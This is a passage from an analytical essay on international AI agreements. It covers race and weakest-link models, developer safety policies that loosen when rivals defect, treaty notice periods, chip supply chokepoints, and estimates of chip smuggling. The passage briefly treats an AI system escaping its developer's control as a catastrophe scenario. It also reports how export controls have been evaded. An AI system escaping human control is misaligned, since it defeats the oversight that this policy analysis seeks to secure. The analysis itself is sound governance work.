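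The developers' risks are probably partly shared and partly independent. If about half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from independent mistakes, the total risk starts at 5.9%. It falls to 2.4% if four of the five developers show restraint, and to 0.6% if all five do. An agreement among only four would then achieve 66% of the reduction that all five could achieve, compared with 79% if the risks were independent and nothing if they were entirely shared.

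One advantage of a shared flaw is that it may have a shared remedy. If one developer discovers the flaw and publishes a fix, the others can use it, and part of the weakest-link problem becomes a best-shot problem. This works only if the defector is willing to use the fix.

### The case for a true weakest link

Together, these differences are strong reasons to think the five-developer example is too optimistic. One system or one release could cause a catastrophe, it might be irreversible, and the same flaw might threaten every developer that has not taken precautions. The example also treats the defector as an average developer, but the one that refuses restraint is likely to be the one that thinks the danger is smallest, and it may therefore take the fewest precautions.

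In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several actors who can each take some step alone and who each want only what is best for everyone. Each actor estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the group avoids it only if nobody overestimates its value enough to act, so the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize the most.

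In their main illustration, the step has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. For N actors, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ.

If each actor independently has about a 16% chance of going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 29% for two actors, 50% for four, 65% for six and 97% for twenty. The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a historical example. Many landowners could have released them, and in 1859 Thomas Austin did, reportedly expecting that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

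The release of a dangerous model's weights fits this analysis well, because one release is enough to make them public and nobody can take it back. With about half a dozen well-intentioned developers, it is more likely than not that at least one would release a model that should have been kept private. Real developers also have commercial reasons to release a model, which the analysis leaves out. But developers who study the same evidence will make similar errors, which lowers the chance that one of them is far more optimistic than the rest.

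The unilateralist's curse is also milder among two actors than among twenty, so it helps that few states are capable. However, the number of states that can reach a given level of capability stays small for only months.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. One is for each actor to require a larger expected benefit before it acts alone, with a higher bar the more actors there are. Another is a majority vote among everyone able to take the step. With two capable states, a majority means both, so each would have a veto. In the numerical example, a veto cuts the chance of a harmful step from 29% to under 3%. It also blocks some good steps. If the true value were +1, the chance of going ahead would fall from 97% to 71%. When a step is irreversible, wrongly blocking it is probably better than wrongly allowing it, because the two states can still approve it later.

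One objection to giving the group so much power is that dissenters who acted alone have sometimes done a great deal of good. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse was a useful counterweight. Neither reply settles how cautious developers should be today. The objection is more persuasive for a release with modest risks than for one that might help kill millions of people, since the benefits would rarely match that harm.

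### Defectors that lag, and defences that leaders build

The weakest-link argument holds only if the defector has a model capable of causing the catastrophe, and a defector that lags behind the frontier may not have one. By the time it trains a model of a given level, more careful developers will have tested similar models for months and may have found how they fail. If its system escaped, others would also already have better ones. A defector a year behind therefore probably adds much less to the risk of losing control than one in the lead, and the five equal risks in the example exaggerate its importance.

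This reply depends on the leaders staying ahead. It works well if restraint means better testing and security, which reduce a developer's lead only slightly. If restraint means that the leaders stop training more capable models, a defector three months behind catches up in roughly three months, so a pause that the nearest followers don't join may be useful only briefly.

A lag does less to prevent misuse, because an old model stays dangerous unless the world has prepared for it in the meantime.

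The leaders' other option is to prepare, using their better models to find vulnerabilities, detect attacks and develop vaccines before the defector's model arrives. One capable developer can do much of this work for everyone. If these defences halved the defector's 8.9% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk in the five-developer example would fall from 9.6% to 5.2%.

But a defence, once invented, also has to be widely used. The world had a smallpox vaccine long before it eradicated the disease, which required getting the vaccine used in every country. Likewise, a software fix doesn't protect a hospital that never installs it. Barrett also warns that countries tend to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist attack, since most of the benefit goes to others, and relatively more on limiting the damage to themselves, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A government confident in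 its AI defences might similarly neglect to restrain its own developers, leaving less well-defended countries exposed.

Both replies are stronger when the defector is behind the frontier and the danger develops slowly. They offer little against a defector at the frontier whose system could do irreparable harm the first time it fails. In that case, AI comes close to being a true weakest-link problem.

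### Agreements that are only as good as their weakest member

In weakest-link problems, a country that does less than the others lowers the result for itself as well, so it doesn't benefit from free-riding in the way it can with climate change. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) applies this to treaties and finds that players who are all alike don't need to coordinate their policies. Coordination would help players who differ, but it fails unless some of them compensate others.

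An example with two states shows why. Suppose each unit of common safety is worth 4 to a worried state and 1 to a relaxed one, and that an effort of g costs a state g²/2. The relaxed state stops at an effort of 1 because any more would cost it more than it gains. The worried state would like a level of 4, but any effort of its own above 1 is wasted. The best level for the two together is 2.5. Moving from 1 to 2.5 would make the worried state 3.4 better off and the relaxed one 1.1 worse off. The relaxed state will refuse unless the worried state pays it at least 1.1, which is well below what the worried state gains. If the two were equally worried, both would choose the best level without a treaty.

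For AI, this suggests that a joint limit on the United States and China could fail because one of them fears the technology less. Demanding equal effort would not solve that, but the more worried state might help by offering to share safety methods or pay for testing, both of which would make restraint easier for the other. Advanced chips would be a more valuable offer, but they would also strengthen a rival.

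With suitable payments, differences between the players can even help an agreement hold. Caparrós and Finus find that agreements tend to be stable when most members would do little on their own and a few would do much more, and that even an agreement including everyone can then last. But the differences that make an agreement stable also tend to leave little to gain from it. A group of two can't have such a lopsided distribution, so the finding would matter only if more states could train frontier models.

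Players who are alike can still fail, because each has to trust the others to do their part. The best-known experiment on this is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. In each round, 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each then received

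$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30, the maximum, if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody could gain by doing less than the rest, yet effort in the large groups fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the players were choosing 1, the lowest level.

Pairs who played the same game coordinated far better. Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in a small group but not in a large one. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others has a 95% chance of choosing 7, the highest effort, and will otherwise choose 1, the lowest. In a pair, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average, compared with a certain $0.70 from choosing 1. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose 7 is only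 49%, so choosing 7 earns just under $0.69 on average, and 1 becomes the better choice.

Some of the pairs also stayed together from round to round. According to Crawford, this was the only version in which players seemed to choose partly to influence what others would do later. In the other versions, they used past results mainly to predict what others would do. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly are in a similar position, since each can show good faith and expect the other to notice.

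Another version made effort free. In the large groups, 84% of the players chose 7 in the first round and 96% did so by the fifth. When the experimenters brought back the original cost, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84% of the players were choosing the lowest level. Cheap safety measures might therefore spread easily among many developers. But a record of cooperating on cheap measures would be poor evidence that the same group will cooperate on expensive ones.

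### What this means for a small membership

These results favor a small agreement, as long as its members include everyone able to cause the catastrophe. The risk depends on the lowest effort by any developer in the world, including those outside the agreement. Even two states that trust each other completely are still exposed if an outside developer can do the same damage. An agreement between the United States and China is therefore enough only for dangers that nobody else can cause, which excludes the misuse of models that anyone can already download.

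Coordination is much easier between states than between developers. The two countries have eleven leading developers between them. If each developer were 95% confident that any one of the others would hold back, it could be only 60% confident that all ten would. Under a treaty between the two states, backed by domestic law, each government would have to trust only one other. The voluntary pledges companies have signed so far don't have this advantage.

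The eradication of smallpox shows that a weakest-link effort can succeed even when it depends on every country, although it came close to failing. Barrett cites estimates that about $100 million in international aid contributed to savings and other benefits of $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help, and rich countries gained from paying because they could stop vaccinating once it was eradicated. Their voluntary contributions were still small. The last country with smallpox also had a strong reason to eliminate it, because doing so would complete the eradication and let that country stop vaccinating too.

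In the Texas game, a player who expected everyone else to choose 7 did best by choosing 7 too. A frontier developer that expected all its rivals to hold back might instead see a chance to take the lead, and judge the profit or military advantage worth the added danger. Barrett makes this distinction for disease eradication. If the last country would rather not act even after all the others have, the problem changes from coordination to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. Trust is then not enough, even between two states, and the agreement needs some way to detect and penalize defection.

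## How one defection can lead others to drop their restraint

In the five-developer example, four developers kept their safeguards whatever the fifth did, but real developers might not. A developer that skips testing can release its next model sooner, and rivals who fear losing customers or a military lead may cut their own testing to keep up. If the other four dropped their safeguards in response, the total risk would rise from 2.8% back to 9.6%, even though the defector itself had become no more dangerous.

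### A race in which only the winner's precautions count

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is

c − s,

so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, and that team's safety alone decides what happens next. With probability s the project succeeds, and with probability 1 − s it ends in disaster for everyone.

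Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that one team has a capability of 0.8, its only rival has 0.5, both know this, and e = 1. If both take full precautions, the leader wins safely and the follower gets nothing. The follower can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which puts it narrowly ahead with almost a 70% chance of success. The leader then cuts its own precautions to get back in front, and the two continue in turn until the follower has no precautions left to cut. The follower's score is then 0.5, which the leader can match with a safety of 0.3. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

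In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, capped at 1. At e = 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. The follower could still win by cutting its safety below 0.3, but it would gain no more than by letting the safer leader win. In both cases the follower loses the race, so its own precautions don't affect the outcome, but the leader still cuts its safety because the follower is willing to cut its own.

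Armstrong and his co-authors then average over many races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The next table uses their formulas with µ = 1, so a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all precautions.

| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
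| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

(Percentages are the chance of disaster.)

More teams make the race more dangerous throughout the table. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The general pattern is another reason to prefer an agreement between two governments over one among eleven developers.

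Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Enmity between the United States and China may be high. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could therefore provoke a race it might otherwise avoid.

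Knowledge has the least intuitive effect, since teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This is awkward for a Paris-style review, which is meant to help by making each party's position visible. But frontier developers already publish test scores for the models they release, so the safest case is hardly available to them. The model also doesn't cover reviews of safeguards, because its three cases differ only in what teams know about capability. A review that disclosed each developer's precautions to rivals, but little about its unreleased models, might avoid the problem. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

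The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the race. It assumes a single race with a single finish, in which every precaution slows a developer down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, and a developer that finishes second can still do well. The model also keeps the leader's lead fixed, whereas a real leader's lead shrinks during a pause. Since a smaller lead means less safety in the model, a pause that lets a rival catch up could make the rest of the race more dangerous.

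Sharing the prize can reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the example with e = 1, if each team pledges half and considers a donated prize only 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54. Both teams are better off, because the leader gives up some of the prize but is much more likely to survive and keep the rest. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to leave such a pledge after they learn who is ahead. But their version takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal can block it.

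### When rivals can hold back together

In the race model, teams cannot make agreements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, consider when developers could reach one and keep it. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They start from a choice between developing responsibly and cutting corners, and compare a developer's expected payoffs. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back too when

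p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here a is its payoff if both hold back, b if only it holds back, c if only it cuts corners, and d if both cut corners.

Suppose that a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. The developer should hold back if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will too. If a fine reduces the gain from cheating, c, from 3 to 2, the threshold falls to 50%. Raising b from 0 to 1, by making it less harmful to a developer to be the only careful one, has the same effect. But if c is 5, the two are in a prisoners' dilemma, and each does better by cheating however sure it is that the other will hold back.

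Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when developers trust one another, gain a lot from joint restraint, lose little by holding back alone, gain little by cheating alone, and would all suffer badly if everyone cheated. Cooperation is harder between close competitors, because speeding up slightly could change who leads. It is also harder when one developer takes the danger less seriously than the rest, because the others will doubt that this developer will hold back.

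Askell and colleagues do not think competition always ruins safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but regulation, lawsuits and wary customers make unsafe drugs expensive for them. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish one another later for cheating, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single encounter.

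When one company shows less trust in another, the other has reason to respond in kind, so a misunderstanding could start the same spiral of distrust as a real defection. A little forgiveness is therefore useful, but it is hard for an AI developer to decide how much is safe when its rival may be only three months behind.

### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

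| Own choice | Steps forward | Payoff if the rival chose Safe | Payoff if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time in the 60% version therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small round payoffs and faced no risk of a setback.

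These rules made a slight lead very valuable. If two players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each earns 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, the player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and their expected earnings rise to 99. One would expect some unsafe play from anyone who did this calculation.

The players often chose Unsafe. The share was 64% in the 10% version and 56% in both the 60% and 90% versions. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

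The findings about rivals come from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players' choices from the second round onward. It estimates changes in the odds of an unsafe choice, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a safe one. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, multiplying the odds by 2.3 raises the probability to 70%, and multiplying them by 1.3 raises it to 57%. The size of the effects depends heavily on the statistical model:

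| Statistical model | Odds after the rival chose Unsafe | Odds for each step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Each influence separate | × 2.3 (P < .001) | × 0.9 (not significant) |
| Influences can interact | × 1.8 (P = .002) | × 1.3 (P = .048) |
| Influences can interact, and some pairs are more reckless overall | × 1.3 (P = .057) | × 1.3 (P = .064) |

(The figures in the last two rows are for players who had just chosen Safe. Those for each step behind also assume that the rival had.)

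A rival's unsafe choice was associated with more unsafe play in all three statistical models, though the association was much weaker in the one that allows for differences between pairs. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Falling behind made no clear difference in the simplest model, and in the second it was associated with less unsafe play among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. These results don't show that one player's choice caused the other's. The rival's last move was partly a response to earlier moves, so two players could appear to copy each other because of something that happened several rounds before.

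Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out which simple strategies would do well under these rules. When the maximum risk was 10%, playing Unsafe from the start did best. When it was 90%, the best strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice. Two players who use this strategy both stay safe unless one plays Unsafe by mistake, which the other then copies. Either player would also switch to Unsafe after meeting a rival who begins with it.

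The experiment is moderately good evidence that people respond to others' recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, even when the risk falls on them. It can't show how strongly companies or governments would react. Executives have months to decide, lawyers to consult and reputations to protect, while these players had two minutes a round and a few pounds at stake. It is hard to guess whether real rivals would react more or less strongly than the players did. They have more reason to be careful, because an AI disaster could harm everyone, while a setback in the experiment harmed only the winner. But a company might do far more to avoid losing its market than a volunteer would do for £2. The players also couldn't talk, make promises or report each other, so the results provide little evidence about whether a pledge would have stopped the risk-taking from escalating.

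### What the companies' policies allow

Companies' safety policies are better evidence about real developers, because two of the three leading American developers have written down how a rival's conduct would affect their own.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a section on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what others have already created. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment does not increase the overall level of risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). It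 does not appear to have invoked the marginal risk clause publicly.

The condition about overall risk may be less strict than it sounds. If a rival's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, releasing a second one might seem to add very little risk. Two developers could each reason this way about the other's last release and weaken their safeguards step by step, without either thinking it had made the world more dangerous.

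Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive explained the decision by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

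The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Several commitments depend on rivals. The first two concern models able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically:

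| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks the lead is gone |
| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
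| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases not listed |

The second commitment is conditional cooperation, much like the strategy of copying a rival's last move. It could support an agreement, because if the others behaved better, Anthropic would have to do better too. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all the competitors at that level, so it does not apply if even one frontier developer is unrestrained or merely keeps its safeguards secret.

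Anthropic has set some conditions on using a rival's conduct to justify proceeding. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision and what the company did to encourage regulation. These rules make a retreat from restraint more visible, but they leave the decision with Anthropic and bodies attached to it.

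The February change is the closest thing so far to a real case of competition weakening restraint. No defection came before it, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Expecting others to defect was sufficient to prompt the change, as it would be in the race model.

Competition may not be the whole explanation. A promise to pause would have become more expensive as Anthropic's sales grew, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, and it argues in the policy itself that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. The case shows that a self-set pledge is easy to weaken, but it is less clear why Anthropic weakened this one.

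Google DeepMind's position is milder. In its latest policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. That is a reason to want a common standard, but it does not by itself permit the company to lower its own. An internal body must approve a documented safety case before a broad release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, so a quiet relaxation could be hard to detect even without a clause that explicitly allows one.

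### From a state's pledge to a company's conduct

All these policies belong to companies, but the parties to a Paris-style agreement would be states. A treaty does not normally bind a private company directly. If the United States pledged to have every frontier model tested before release, OpenAI could ignore the pledge until an American law or regulation required the tests and an agency could check compliance and punish violations. The companies signed the White House commitment, but no such law backs it.

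National and regional law can apply to developers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. GovAI, in turn, describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian and EU rules and for New York's law.

A law also changes the incentive to follow a defector. A company can release itself from its own promise when a rival misbehaves, but a legal duty to test continues whatever the rival does. A law that only requires each developer to publish a framework and follow it gives less protection, because the framework can still include a clause that releases the developer when a rival misbehaves. Askell and colleagues point to a similar difference between two self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a government regulator behind it that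 can impose real sanctions, and it has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, which lacks one.

It therefore matters whether a defector is inside a state that has made a pledge. Suppose the United States and China have both promised to restrain their developers, and Meta ignores the limits. Washington can order it to stop, inspect its data centers and fine it. If Washington does nothing, China will have to judge whether Washington was unable to act or secretly approved. One company's breach can then become a dispute between states, and China may release all its developers from their limits. Prompt enforcement at home would be the best way to prevent this.

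If only the United States has pledged and the defector is Moonshot, a Chinese developer, no pledging government has authority over it. Other governments can offer inducements or apply pressure from outside, and American developers will ask why they should accept limits that their competitor does not face. A defector covered by the agreement could also escape it by moving to a country without limits.

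Governments may also see a defection where there is none. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two states could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. In the experiment, by contrast, each player saw what the other had chosen.

### How quickly others would have to respond

How quickly states respond to a defection depends partly on what the defector has to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used for training. A state outside the treaty that had been far behind then obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center. How much notice should a member have to give before it can leave the treaty and race ahead?

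The fastest completed build of a frontier data center took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build will take 12. Finke uses the shorter figure to recommend a four-month notice period, so that members would be free of their commitments by the time the outsider's site was ready. Under the Paris Agreement's one-year notice period, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would stay bound for eight months after the site was finished.

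Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can leave with three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its own policy | No advance notice; it publishes the change by the day it takes effect |
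| Anthropic issues its next regular risk report | 3 to 6 months |
| Fastest completed build of a frontier data center | About 4 months |
| Notice to leave Finke's treaty | 4 months |
| Notice to leave the Paris Agreement | 12 months, after the first three years |
| Next round of Paris pledges | 5 years |

At the fastest pace so far, a developer could build 15 such data centers one after another between two rounds of Paris pledges. Governments also submit their pledges late. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the pledge due that February, a delay longer than the fastest build.

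The four months are only a rough guide. An outsider may need longer, since it would still have to train its model after finishing the data center. It may also need less time, because more efficient algorithms could force the treaty to set a lower cap, and smaller data centers are faster to build. Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's expansion, but good chip monitoring would give them an earlier warning.

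Above all, the calculation assumes the defector is a newcomer. The leading American and Chinese developers already have data centers, so one of them could defect by skipping a month of testing or starting a larger training run. Others might not find out until the model was released. Even Anthropic, which has promised to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, will generally do so in its next regular report, up to six months later.

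Rivals could then react in different ways, and the harmful reaction is the fastest. A company can shorten its testing the same day, whereas a government that wants to stop the defector may need weeks to establish the facts and months to pass a law. An agreement could reduce this delay if governments settled in advance who investigates a suspected breach, how quickly, and what the others will refrain from doing in the meantime.

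Easy exit also has a drawback, because each member knows that the others could be gone in four months. Finke recommends the withdrawal clause mainly because some state outside the treaty might reach the frontier, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. An agreement that included every state able to catch up could therefore bind its members to a longer notice period.

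Finke's treaty would also last five years at first, but a fixed limit would apply from the start. Events would have to trigger reviews of frontier AI, rather than a five-year schedule like the Paris Agreement's. Anthropic's own rules already require it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. A treaty could require each capable state to report such a model to the others within the same 30 days.

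## What states without frontier developers can add, and what leaving them out costs

Most of the arguments so far favor a small agreement among the states that can train frontier models. The other 190 or so have no frontier developer to restrain. The case for including them is that some make chips, host data centers or sit on smuggling routes, and all of them use AI and have people exposed to its dangers. How many states an agreement needs depends on which of these issues it is meant to address.

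| Function | States it needs | Is a self-set pledge enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the supply of chips | Five main producers, perhaps a dozen in all | For some reporting, but seldom for withholding |
| Watching large data centers | Every state that hosts one | No |
| Stopping smuggled chips | States on the trade routes, which can change | No |
| Setting conditions for selling AI services | A few large markets | No |
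| Reporting incidents and testing models locally | As many as possible | Yes |
| Giving those at risk a say | All | No; the capable states need a duty to inform and consult |

### Supply: who makes the chips

Haydn Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the companies that matter most to AI chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in chip production have only one to three suppliers, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59.

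Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three bottlenecks: advanced processor wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the wafers and controls nearly all the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

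| Producer | What it could withhold | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Finished AI chips, design software, some memory | The buyer of each large batch of chips |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | How many AI chips it makes, and for whom |
| Netherlands | The most advanced printing machines | Where each machine goes |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | How much each customer buys |
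| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Sales to new factories |

A chip has to go through every step of production, so a monopolist at any one step can stop production alone. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold a chipmaking machine that no other country can supply. A self-set pledge might therefore be enough for the Dutch, who would lose sales but not to a competitor. In memory chips, however, American companies could replace a South Korean supplier that stopped selling. The South Korean and American governments would each want the other to have a binding duty before giving up sales.

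Packaging and memory are especially good places to count AI chips. Epoch AI found that in 2025, four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of both but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Reports on packaging and memory would therefore reveal most AI chip production, and restricting them would do relatively little harm to phone and laptop makers.

The five main producers can't control supply by themselves, because trade also runs through other countries. In 2025, China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, but only about $2 billion directly from the United States, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The 15 largest exporters account for 85% to 90% of world exports in each category of goods used for AI, according to Atradius, a credit insurer. An agreement on supply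 therefore needs a particular dozen or so states, and including a hundred others would add very little.

Taiwan, one of the participants a pledge system would need most, is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its own territory. A treaty open only to UN members would leave out the place that makes nearly all the leading AI chips. One way around this may be to place obligations on companies, as American export rules already do for those that fabricate and package advanced chips.

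Many supply states already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the materials, energy and chips that AI requires. It grew from 7 signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Its declaration is a non-binding statement of intent, as Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes, and the group aims to expand the supply of AI. Pax Silica shows that these states can organize quickly, but it is poor evidence that they would agree to withhold anything for safety.

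### Location: where a developer could go

A developer that faces limits at home could train its models abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They intended to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. The engineers were avoiding American export controls, but a developer could also train abroad to avoid a safety rule.

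Researchers can also move to states outside an agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, warns that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to such a state could greatly help its developers. A member state could cheat by secretly moving its own research to a country that nobody monitors.

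A country's ability to train a frontier model depends more on the size of its data centers than on their number. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Germany does not have more AI compute than China. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors, close to the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, one such site could finish the same run in 29 days.

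The capable states can do something about this by themselves, by regulating their own companies wherever they work. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses this approach against China. A data center anywhere needs a license for advanced American chips if it provides significant compute to companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The MIRI team proposes a similar rule that would make it illegal for citizens and companies of member states to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere.

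But only the host state can easily send inspectors into a data center or make its operator report large training runs. Belfield warns of "compute havens", whose loose rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money. A state hoping to earn money this way would be unlikely to pledge to stop, so hosts need a binding duty. The duty has to cover every state with a site large enough for frontier training. That is far fewer than 190 states, but the list would need regular updates as states buy more chips.

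### Diversion: how Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers can easily get chips past existing export controls when other states don't help enforce them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's AI compute. That many chips would be enough for 22 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, although the smugglers sold them to many different buyers.

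Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends.

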